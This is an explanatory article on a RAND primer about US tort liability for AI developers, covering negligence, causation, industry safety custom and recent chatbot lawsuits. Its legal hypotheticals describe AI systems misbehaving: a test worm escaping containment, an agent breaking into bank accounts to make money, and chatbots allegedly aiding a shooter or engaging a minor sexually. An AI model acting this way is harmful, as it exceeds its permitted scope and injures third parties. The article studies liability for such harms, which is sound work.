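# Conor Downey and the RAND primer on US tort liability for large-scale AI harm

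## The report, its authors and the tort law behind it

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* is a 65-page report from 2024 by the Global and Emerging Risks division of RAND, an American policy research organisation. It explains when American law makes the developers of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the companies that train and release AI models, pay for serious harm connected with their models. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The report is subtitled *A Primer for Developers and Policymakers* and is meant for people without legal training who want to know how much liability AI development can bring and how a company might reduce it.

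In the summary, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey (2024) describe their subject as models that "inflict, or are used to inflict, large-scale harm". This covers a model that malfunctions as well as one that a criminal misuses. The summary gives no threshold, in deaths or dollars, for large-scale harm. The authors do discuss damage that affects many states and compensation bills that could bankrupt a developer, which gives a rough idea of the scale they have in mind.

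Their main finding is that AI developers already face considerable liability under existing tort law, especially if they build or release models without rigorous safety procedures and the practices that leading firms follow. A developer can lower its exposure by taking care, because care makes an accident less likely and, if one happens anyway, makes a court less likely to hold the developer responsible.

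The authors also stress how uncertain the law is. Exposure can still be "considerable" if it means the prospect of facing plausible lawsuits, whether or not the plaintiffs would win. A company can spend a great deal on a suit even if it would eventually have won.

The report devotes the most space, about twelve pages, to negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. Shorter chapters cover products liability, abnormally dangerous activities and public nuisance. The last chapter before the conclusion covers two possible defenses for developers: the First Amendment's protection of speech, and Section 230, the statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

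### The authors

Ketan Ramakrishnan is an associate professor at Yale Law School who has written several times on AI liability. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), he, van der Merwe and Anderljung gave tort law an important but subsidiary role and said that society should probably prefer regulation if it had to choose between the two. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defended negligence as the best foundation for AI liability, against scholarship that mostly favours stricter rules.

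Gregory Smith is a policy analyst at RAND with a law degree from Columbia, according to Lawfare's profile. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs, where Smith was a visiting fellow, says Smith has also worked on a long-running series of crisis simulations about national security risks from the most advanced AI models, and on research about the American defence industry.

Conor Downey has no other publicly known writing on AI. The name is not rare, so a lawyer or researcher who shares it may be a different person. The report presents the three authors' joint views, but Ramakrishnan's later arguments are not evidence of what Smith or Downey thinks.

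### Law that judges make

American tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed many of its basic principles, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. This judge-made law, called common law, develops case by case. A court looks for the principle behind earlier decisions, applies it to the facts at hand, and leaves a ruling that later courts can follow, narrow or decline to extend.

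The most important principle for AI is a general duty, independent of any contract, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. So a hospital that never bought an AI product may still have a claim against the developer whose model crippled its computers, even if no statute mentions AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the RAND report on this point and describes tort liability as "America's current default governance mechanism for frontier AI development".

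In Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Some states may also apply the special rules for defective products, but whether AI models count as products is an open question. The common law develops only when people bring cases, and in 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues saw little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. Two years later Ramakrishnan could list a first batch of suits. Several concern people who killed themselves after long exchanges with a chatbot, which is harm on a much smaller scale than a disaster with thousands of victims.

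Legislatures can change or replace judge-made tort law. Congress did so for civilian nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up a special liability regime with compulsory insurance. This is harder for Congress than for a state legislature because tort law is traditionally a state matter. A federal statute needs constitutional authority, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it may displace state law entirely or leave some of it in place, depending on how Congress drafts it.

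### What a court can order

A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which are meant to restore the injured person to the position they were in before the harm. If carelessness destroys $3,000 worth of property, the defendant may owe the owner $3,000. Compensation can also cover pain and suffering. In a large AI accident, most of the damages would probably be compensatory because so many people would have losses to claim for.

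Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish a defendant, but they reserve them for outrageous or reckless conduct. In a national sample of state civil trials from 2005, the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that winning plaintiffs who had asked for punitive damages received them in 30% of trials. The median award was $64,000, and 13% of the cases had awards of $1 million or more. Those figures are two decades old and come from everyday tort and contract disputes, so they are a poor guide to the size of an award after a catastrophe. They do suggest that even a winning plaintiff should not count on receiving punitive damages. The Supreme Court has since tightened the limits on such awards, according to *An Introduction to American Tort Law*.

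Much less often, a court issues an injunction, an order to stop some continuing conduct. An injunction might in principle require an AI developer to take a dangerous model offline. It would achieve much less if the developer had already published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy could keep running it.

### One accident under several states' laws

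Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case to which many different rules could apply. Researchers at an AI company prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test of its abilities. The worm exploits a weakness in the company's containment, escapes, and damages machines around the world.

Suppose three of the victims are American, each in a different state, and none in the developer's own. In the first state, monitors fail at a hospital and patients are injured. In the second, a chemical plant loses control of a valve and a fire causes $100 million of damage. In the third, the cooling shuts down at a food warehouse and $10 million of stock spoils. The patients, the plant and the warehouse have different lawyers and evidence, and each may prefer to sue in their home state, so the developer could face parallel suits over a single mistake.

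Each court has to decide which state's tort law governs. The traditional rule applied the law of the place of injury, which would have settled the matter here. Symeonides (2024) reports that more than forty American jurisdictions have abandoned that rule. A widely used replacement applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the event and the parties. *Tentative Draft No. 3* (2022), part of a project to restate these choice-of-law rules, lists what courts weigh under that approach: where the injury and the conduct happened, where the parties live, and where any relationship between them was centred. In the plant's case, the place of injury favours the law of the plant's state and the place of the careless test favours the law of the developer's, so neither party can be sure which law applies before a judge rules.

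Symeonides found that in cross-border torts between parties from different places, most courts end up applying whichever of the two laws favours the plaintiff. If that pattern holds for AI, a developer gains little from having its offices in a lenient state. Courts will tend to apply the developer's home law when it is the harsher of the two.

The choice can be worth a fortune, because states disagree about basic matters such as who pays when several people are at fault. Suppose the chemical plant had a small network contractor who left an old connection open. A jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer and 80% to the contractor, who has no money. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, set out the competing rules:

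- Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The developer pays $20 million and the plant bears the rest of its loss.
- Under joint and several liability, the plant may collect everything from any defendant who is partly at fault. The developer can owe the full $100 million.
- Some states use a compromise under which only a defendant with most of the fault, 51% in one common version, can owe the whole sum. The developer is back to $20 million.

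The victim's own carelessness can also reduce or eliminate what it recovers. If the warehouse had put off a security update and the jury found it 10% at fault, comparative negligence would reduce its $10 million claim to $9 million. Under contributory negligence, an older and harsher rule, it would recover nothing. A middle version bars only victims who bear half the fault or more, so the warehouse would still recover $9 million.

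Caps on damages also differ by state. The Congressional Research Service's *Medical Malpractice Liability Reform* (2011) tabulates, for all fifty states, the limits on punitive damages and on compensation for pain and suffering, as well as the standard of proof for punitive damages. Patients with the same injuries could therefore recover different sums in different states.

### Juries and settlements

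The central standard in negligence is "reasonable care", and even when the governing law is settled, jurors with no background in machine learning will often decide whether a developer met it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give this as one reason tort liability is hard to predict, particularly for a new technology.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues offers some evidence of how such jurors might reason. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to a loss, including a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a case of lost data. The participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system itself. Some 36% blamed the system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the participants to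 divide the fault again. Some of the system's share went to the user or the victim, instead of the company, in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how one calculates the shift.

That shift could decide the food warehouse's case. A few points of stray blame would cost it a few hundred thousand dollars under comparative negligence and its whole claim under contributory negligence. Jurors may not adjust even if they know this. In the last stage of the experiment, participants learned the legal rules and saw on a live calculator what their percentages meant in money, but they rarely moved a party across one of the thresholds. The study is a limited guide to a catastrophe because its participants answered a survey about fairly ordinary losses, while real jurors hear weeks of evidence and argue with each other.

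A developer in this position has good reason to settle before a verdict. Suppose that, in a state with joint and several liability, both sides give the plant's $100 million claim a 30% chance of winning. A trial would cost the developer $8 million and the plant $5 million. On average, the developer would lose $38 million by going to trial, including its costs, and the plant would gain $25 million after its own. Any settlement between those two figures leaves both better off. The developer might well pay towards the top of the range, since a trial carries a 30% chance of a $100 million verdict and it still faces the hospital and warehouse suits.

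The same calculation applies to a liability insurer if it is the one paying. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect that the cost and risk of litigating a plausible suit will often push a developer or its insurer into a costly settlement. The vast majority of viable tort claims settle, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, and the rest can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. It is harder to say how often an insurer would be involved, because in 2024 public records did not make clear whether the leading AI developers had liability insurance.

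The first prominent AI case followed this course. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) recounts how Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and how a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit in 2025. News of a settlement covering that case and four related ones came in January 2026. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs had filed the cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The companies avoided five trials, and no jury in any of those states decided what reasonable care required of them.

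## How a negligence claim against an AI developer works

A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Causation has two parts. The breach is the factual cause if the injury would not have happened without it, and the proximate cause if the link is also close enough for liability to be fair. The plaintiff's case must be more likely right than wrong, as Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. Carelessness that hurts nobody is not grounds for a claim. If the worm in the earlier example had never left the company's computers, no one could have sued over the weak containment.

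### Duty

Most negligence suits pass this stage without argument because the general duty of care is broad. An AI developer's duty extends well beyond selling a finished product. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can cover using a model in risky ways inside the company, protecting its weights poorly against theft, and releasing it openly. A developer could therefore owe compensation for an attack by someone who stole the weights.

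The kind of injury is a more serious limit, because courts extend the duty to purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow cases. The owner of the burnt chemical plant can sue for the fire, but a paint manufacturer that loses a month's sales because the plant can't supply it probably cannot, since the fire didn't damage the manufacturer's own property. Choi explains that courts fear boundless liability for such losses and prefer to leave them to contracts, although a minority of courts allow recovery where the liability has a clear limit.

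This could exclude much of the damage from a large AI accident. If a worm froze card payments for a week, shops might lose billions of dollars in sales and have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan gives the smaller examples of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer and a chatbot whose sexual conversation causes a child severe distress. Under existing doctrine, the developer owes no duty in either case, however careless it was. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

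### Breach and the Hand formula

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. The standard is objective, so an amateur who releases a model cannot plead ignorance of a common technique. But Choi thinks a reasonable developer need not adopt research so new that few people use it in practice. Courts also look at what other firms do (see the next section) and at whether the defendant broke a statute.

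Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety statute can by itself prove breach. Megan Garcia relied on this doctrine in her suit over her son's suicide, alleging that a chatbot's sexual exchanges with him violated a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let that claim go ahead.

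Where neither custom nor statute settles the matter, lawyers often turn to a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

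Many precautions reduce a risk without removing it. For these, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose a filter on a model's answers would cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The filter would prevent 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million, in expected harm, which is five times its cost, so leaving it out looks negligent.

B can include more than the developer's own spending. If the filter also blocked medical researchers and cost them $9 million in lost work, the total burden would be $11 million, and the developer could reasonably leave the filter out. Negligence therefore takes into account the benefits a model brings other people, which Ramakrishnan counts as an advantage over stricter rules.

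P, the probability of harm, is the hardest number to estimate. With a burden of $2 million, negligence depends on whether the precaution would have cut the risk by more than 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small for a disaster that has never happened. Even if developers had released 100 similar models without a catastrophe, that record would be statistically compatible with a risk of about 3% per model, which is far too imprecise to settle the case. Laboratory tests can show that a model can help someone make a pathogen, but they reveal much less about how many people will try or how many of them will overcome the other obstacles.

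Each side can therefore find an expert whose estimate suits it. Jurors also judge how likely the disaster was after it has happened, when the probability may seem higher than it did beforehand. They normally hear only the words "reasonable care", so the formula helps lawyers organise their arguments more than it helps jurors reach a verdict.

### Factual cause

The plaintiff must next show that reasonable care would have prevented the injury. This may be simple in the worm accident, because proper containment would have kept the worm in. It is harder when the plaintiff alleges that the developer left out a safeguard that might not have worked.

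The filter in the example shows how a plaintiff can prove breach and still lose. If the filter would have lowered the risk from 0.15% to 0.05%, it would have stopped two disasters in three, so the plaintiff can say that it would probably have stopped this one. If it would instead have lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the expected saving is the same $10 million and the omission is just as careless, but the filter would have stopped only one disaster in ten. On those figures alone, the harm would probably have happened anyway, and the claim fails. The plaintiff would need evidence about this particular attack, such as a record of the attacker typing the kind of request that the filter catches.

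A developer can also argue that the attacker would have found the same help in a textbook or a rival's model. Van der Merwe and colleagues rule this out in their example of misuse by assuming that the criminal could not have built a worm without the model, or with a model that had reasonable safeguards, but a real plaintiff would have to prove it.

Some victims will never get that far. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may not learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. The evidence is likely to be better when the developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps the conversations. A criminal who downloads the weights can run the model on a private machine, leaving the developer with no record of its use.

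### Proximate cause

Courts do not hold defendants liable for injuries that are too remote from the breach or that no reasonable person would have foreseen. The general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but the exact way it came about does not. Abungu (2026) expects developers to argue that they could not have imagined an autonomous agent's harmful behaviour. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu answers that a new or obscure chain of events should not excuse them.

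In another of van der Merwe and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to make money, and it breaks into bank accounts to do so. The developer may not have known which bank the agent would choose or how it would get in, but it could still have foreseen that a capable agent might break rules in pursuit of a goal. Choi is not persuaded that the model is an independent actor whose conduct breaks the causal chain, because the developer released a volatile system without proper controls.

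A developer has a better argument against liability when someone else has retrained the model and it behaves quite differently, though this depends on what the retraining was for. People are known to remove models' safeguards, so a company that published its weights would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey advise developers to release potentially dangerous systems in ways that make removal less likely.

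According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. A court might let the injured hospital patients recover damages but reject claims from people harmed less directly, even though the same mistake hurt them all.

### Misuse by third parties

Many feared AI disasters involve a criminal or terrorist using a model. The developer may still be liable, even though it did not want the harm and someone else chose to cause it. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey explain that most American courts hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to do harm if that possibility was reasonably foreseeable. But in practice, some courts require the wrongdoing to have been readily or especially foreseeable, and some refuse liability even when it was.

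Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it can help make biological weapons, and a terrorist uses it to make one. Under the majority approach, years of public warnings about this danger might be enough for the victims' claim to reach a jury. A more demanding judge might require evidence closer to this event, such as an earlier attempt with a similar model or a message from an employee who had obtained working instructions. Another judge might dismiss the suit regardless of what the developer knew, reasoning that companies should not be liable for their customers' crimes.

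Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey see arguments on both sides of foreseeability. Experts openly discuss the misuse of advanced AI, and several leading developers take significant precautions against it, which makes it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. But many of these dangers are new and have never materialised, which helps a developer argue that it could not have foreseen them. The first argument seems stronger, since courts do not usually require an identical earlier accident. It also puts a careful company in an odd position, because its safeguards help to show that it took reasonable care but also show that it knew of the danger.

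When school districts sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over harm to students, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the suit proceed. It narrowed the claims that depended on third-party conduct the companies could not have foreseen.

The RAND report compares AI misuse with gun violence, where states have disagreed about whether a manufacturer should pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability was socially undesirable or too difficult for courts to administer. In 2005, Congress gave the gun industry broad federal protection from liability. AI developers have no equivalent statute, so the differences between state courts matter more for them.

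The comparison with gun makers is also less helpful to the many developers that run chatbots on their own servers. A gun maker loses control of a gun when it sells it, but these developers can watch for dangerous requests, refuse them and close the user's account. A developer that publishes the model's weights instead gives up those powers, and a plaintiff would have to focus on the decision to publish.

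### The Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge suits

Courts are now considering these questions in cases over two shootings. The shootings had far fewer victims than the large-scale harms the RAND report covers, but the judges must still decide when a developer is liable for a user's crime.

The first is the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed in the shooting, sued OpenAI and the alleged gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in May 2026 (*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*). State authorities had already disclosed that ChatGPT gave the shooter information about the time and place that would maximise the number of victims (Martin 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Joshi alleges that Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT covered mass shootings, the lethality of his weapons and the busiest hours at the student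 union, and that ChatGPT never flagged them (Claims Journal 2026).

On causation, CyberScoop quotes Joshi's lawyers calling ChatGPT's unsafe condition a "substantial factor" in the harm. Courts sometimes use that phrase when several causes combine, and meeting that standard may be easier than proving that the shooting would not have happened without the chatbot. A survivor filed a separate federal suit in August, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

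According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court in September 2026 to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December.

For the argument about warnings, the relevant rule is that people generally have no duty to stop a stranger from hurting someone else, but Choi notes an exception for a defendant who actively made the danger worse. If ChatGPT was like a bystander who overheard a plan, OpenAI has a good defence. If ChatGPT supplied useful advice for the attack, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI helped create the danger, and they do not need a special duty to warn.

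*Garcia* gives the plaintiffs some support. Conway found no authority for basing a duty on Character.AI's control over its chatbot, but she found a duty because the defendants had released a product that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control that risk. However, her ruling does not bind the judge in the Florida State case, and the person who died in *Garcia* was the chatbot's user, not the victim of a user's crime.

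OpenAI's claim that it could not have known is also weaker under the approach most courts take to misuse, which requires the plaintiffs to show only that this kind of violence was foreseeable. Before a stricter judge, the outcome could depend on how clearly Ikner's messages pointed to an attack.

OpenAI will find it harder to plead ignorance in the suits over the second shooting, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had flagged and banned the shooter's account the previous June after repeated descriptions of gun violence, and its staff had discussed calling the police but decided against it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article on OpenAI's motion to dismiss. The company denies that it has the duty of a psychotherapist, who must act when a patient clearly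 threatens a particular person.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are good evidence that the company took care, but the plaintiffs can also use them as evidence that its systems repeatedly detected the danger.

They also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, which is harder to prove. In *Garcia*, Conway explained that aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and that carelessly failing to notice it is not enough. Negligence doesn't require actual knowledge, so it is the more promising claim against a company that missed the warning signs.

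### The First Amendment and Section 230

A plaintiff who can prove every element may still face the two defences that the RAND report examines. One is the First Amendment, under which a developer can argue that a model's output is speech and that the public has a constitutional right to receive it. Character.AI made this argument in *Garcia*. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts the company's claim that courts had consistently dismissed negligence claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a child to suicide. The company's examples included suits over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons and Dragons, according to Courthouse News.

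Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots with video games, which courts protect because they communicate ideas. In her view, they had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a person who hands a decision to an AI tool still makes an expressive choice.

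This was a preliminary ruling. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and Character.AI could have raised the defence again later. The free-speech group FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticises the First Amendment analysis as cursory. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The case settled in January 2026, so neither view was tested.

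The same dispute has since come up in the Florida State litigation, where a widow suing over the shooting told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. In a larger disaster, the strength of a First Amendment defence would probably depend on what the model did. Advice on planning an attack is words that a person reads, but a worm that shuts down a hospital does its damage by running on the hospital's computers, so a court would have less reason to treat it as speech.

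Section 230 shields online services from liability for users' posts, but it fits AI poorly because the model generates the answer itself. Choi reports substantial doubts about whether the statute applies. A growing number of courts also allow claims about a service's own design, such as addictive features, despite Section 230. A developer might have a stronger Section 230 defense if its model merely repeated a passage from someone else's website. Conway's order in *Garcia* does not discuss Section 230.

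## How industry safety practices shape the standard of care

Jurors who can't estimate the odds of an unprecedented disaster can still compare a developer's precautions with those of its rivals. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey base their most practical advice on that comparison. If most or many companies in an industry take a precaution, courts will typically treat leaving it out as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that skips a common safety practice therefore increases its exposure to liability, unless it replaces the practice with something comparably rigorous.

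In tort law, industry custom means the precautions that many or most firms in a trade take. Evidence of custom can reduce the calculation a jury must do under the Hand formula. If four of the defendant's rivals paid for a test, they presumably thought it was worth the money, so the plaintiff has less need to prove exactly how much risk the test removes.

### The precautions

The RAND report names six kinds of precaution, which address different routes to harm:

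- Dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model can, for example, help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Without them, a developer might release such a model unawares.
- Fine-tuning, a further round of training, can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also make the model less likely to cause harm on its own, such as by breaking into bank accounts when a user tells it to make money.
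- Monitoring applies to models that the developer hosts and that customers reach through an application programming interface (API). It lets the developer notice a user who is preparing an attack and cut off access.
- Information security protects the model weights from theft. A thief with a copy could run the model where the developer can't watch.
- Safeguards against misuse, such as filters on a model's answers, can catch dangerous requests that the model's training has not taught it to refuse.
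- Careful release methods make it harder for other people to strip out those safeguards, which is a particular danger when a developer publishes the weights.

Not every developer can take all six precautions. A company that publishes its weights can't monitor what people do with them, so it might argue that removing material about pathogens from the training data was a comparable precaution. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) expect frequent disputes about whether a standard meant for one kind of company applies to another.

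### A developer that skips its rivals' test

Suppose five companies sell similar models. Before each release, four of them hire security experts to test whether the model can take over a simulated hospital network. The test costs $500,000 and takes three weeks. The fifth company skips it to launch sooner, and a criminal uses its model to shut down a real hospital. Patients injured because of the shutdown sue the company.

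The patients' expert tells the jury that four of the five developers run the test. The company could answer that its own staff ran an equally demanding one, or that the simulation doesn't suit its model. If it can't give either answer, the patients have strong evidence of breach.

The plaintiffs must still show that the test would have prevented their injuries. Ramakrishnan explains that they might do this by showing that better testing would have led the developer to withhold the model or add safeguards. If the test exposed the same weakness in three of the four rivals' models and each of those companies fixed it, the jury could infer that the defendant would have done the same. If the test had never found a weakness, skipping it probably did not contribute to the injuries.

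The dates also matter. If the rivals started running the test six months after the fifth company's release, their practice shows at most that the test was possible earlier. Hurwitz and Lu point out that courts distinguish what an industry knew and expected at the time from what it could have done. They expect disputes over this distinction to become routine because developers keep updating their models.

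The patients may also have trouble finding an expert witness. According to Ramakrishnan, former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the independent organisations that test models. These organisations also depend on the developers for access, so the people who know the industry's practices best may be reluctant to testify against it.

### The tugboats without radios

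A developer can also cite custom in its own defence, but the protection is limited because a whole trade can be careless. The classic authority is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), decided by Learned Hand, the judge behind the Hand formula. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York. They passed a safe harbour at the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, ran into a gale off New Jersey and lost a barge each. A radio forecast would have warned them to take shelter, but the only radios on board were private sets that didn't work.

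Only one tug line supplied its boats with radios, so the owner had done what most others did. Hand still held the tugs liable, because a reliable set cost little and greatly protected the barges. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

The facts were less extreme than that principle suggests. Hand found no settled custom about radios, since "some had them, some did not". For him, it was enough that some owners had thought radios necessary and were right. This may matter more to AI developers than the famous line about a whole calling, because one careful company can show that a precaution is affordable and effective before most of its rivals adopt it. The hospital patients might therefore win even if only one rival ran the test, although their case would be weaker.

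Later courts have also treated custom as evidence and left the final decision to the judge or jury. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported cases about technologies ranging from ladders to cars and found that complying with a standard was almost never conclusive and that failing to comply was rarely enough by itself. Their sample was fairly small, and they used ChatGPT to help research and draft the article, so the survey is a rough guide. It still suggests that a plaintiff should offer more evidence than a list of other companies' practices.

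In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, the judge let the company cite an engineering standard under which drivers must constantly supervise such systems. In August 2025, the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. The standard classifies automated driving systems but doesn't set a required level of safety, so citing it could not be a complete defense.

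Hurwitz and Lu also think that custom deserves less weight in a new field. Custom is persuasive largely because it reflects what an industry has learned over time, and AI developers have had little time to learn.

### The malpractice alternative

Courts give custom much more weight when they judge doctors and lawyers. A physician is normally liable only for departing from an established practice of the profession. A physician who follows a minority school of thought within the profession can avoid liability even if most physicians strongly disagree with it.

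Choi's *AI Malpractice* asks whether people who build AI models should be held to a professional standard. In the essay on negligence, Choi suggests that a professional standard may fit AI better than reasonable care, because practices are changing quickly and developers and uses vary so much. Experts would have to explain in court what the industry does, and judges could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices.

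The tug owner would probably have won under this rule, since most other tug companies didn't supply radios either. The fifth developer in the hospital example might also win if a respectable minority of AI engineers considered such simulations unreliable.

American courts seem unlikely to defer this much to the AI industry's own norms. Hurwitz and Lu note that AI engineers aren't a licensed, self-regulating profession. A doctor who injures a patient can face a licensing board as well as a lawsuit, but no such body can stop a careless AI engineer from working. If courts deferred to the industry, they would give up their own check on AI companies with no professional regulator to rely on.

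### How a careful developer can raise the standard

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey advise safety-minded developers to create, use and publicise new safety procedures, and to work through industry bodies to make them formal standards. This puts legal pressure on less careful companies, even if no legislature acts.

Suppose the first company to run the hospital test publishes its method and results. Its rivals can no longer say they didn't know about the danger or that no test existed. Some adopt the test because they don't want to face a lawsuit as the only company that didn't use it, and each one that does makes the remaining companies look worse. Ramakrishnan notes that a company's chief lawyer can then tell its leaders that matching or exceeding best practice offers some protection against ruinous damages.

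A formal standard adds to the pressure because an expert witness can rely on it. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts often look at standards when deciding whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group that aims to identify best practices and support safety standards, could help develop such standards for AI.

Industry safety practices cannot shape the standard of care if they stay secret. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) complain in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs are not open enough about their safety measures and tests, which makes it hard to verify the labs' safety claims or establish liability after an accident.

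The history of X-rays shows how quickly litigation can spread a practice. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and many doctors at first thought them more of a toy than a medical tool. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts began admitting X-ray pictures in 1897. Surgeons were soon advised to take them in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Industry customs can also get worse. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices may weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. If the four rivals dropped the hospital test to save three weeks, the fifth company's failure to run it would look normal. The patients would then have to persuade the jury that the whole industry was careless.

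### What could count as custom in late 2026

Hurwitz and Lu describe AI as being in a "pre-standard phase", so a plaintiff would have to gather evidence of custom from several places, including what developers say in their own defence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case, OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had thoroughly tested GPT-4o before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and had published a safety scorecard. Ramakrishnan found that developers sued over a model's dangerous behaviour consistently say they took reasonable precautions. A company that relies on its testing in court will find it harder to argue in another case that testing is optional.

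Companies' published safety policies are also useful evidence, including against the companies that wrote them. Hurwitz and Lu report that when a company departs from its own safety practices, this can count as evidence of negligence if it increases the risk. But a policy doesn't automatically create a legal duty to outsiders, because courts typically also want proof that someone relied on it or that the company's conduct increased the danger.

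General standards are less useful for proving that a developer should have run a particular test. The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers broad principles such as safety and fairness. Choi criticises it for leaving the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment".

### Breaking a statute and departing from custom

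Two state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, may soon provide better evidence. According to Ramakrishnan, both require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic harm and disclose their precautions. The protocols must cover a model's own behaviour as well as misuse. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

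These disclosures could make custom much easier to prove. Lawyers for the hospital patients could compare the five companies' protocols and show the jury what the defendant left out.

Breaking one of these laws would be more serious for a developer than departing from a voluntary practice, because under negligence per se the violation could by itself prove breach. Van der Merwe and colleagues are referring to statutes designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A developer that only departs from custom has more room to argue that its approach was reasonable.

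Not every violation would have this effect. Hurwitz and Lu explain that courts apply negligence per se most readily to laws that prescribe specific conduct, such as using headlights at night. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a New York appeal court refused to treat a practitioner's lack of a medical licence as proof of negligence, because the violation had no logical connection with the alleged carelessness. By the same reasoning, a developer that had good safeguards but failed to publish its protocol might not be negligent. If the developer had no protocol against cyberattacks, the hospital patients would have a much better argument.

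According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts usually treat compliance with statutes as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature says otherwise. Some legislatures have done so for other products. Hurwitz and Lu, for example, cite a Utah statute that presumes a product is not defective if it complied with certain standards, though a plaintiff can rebut the presumption.

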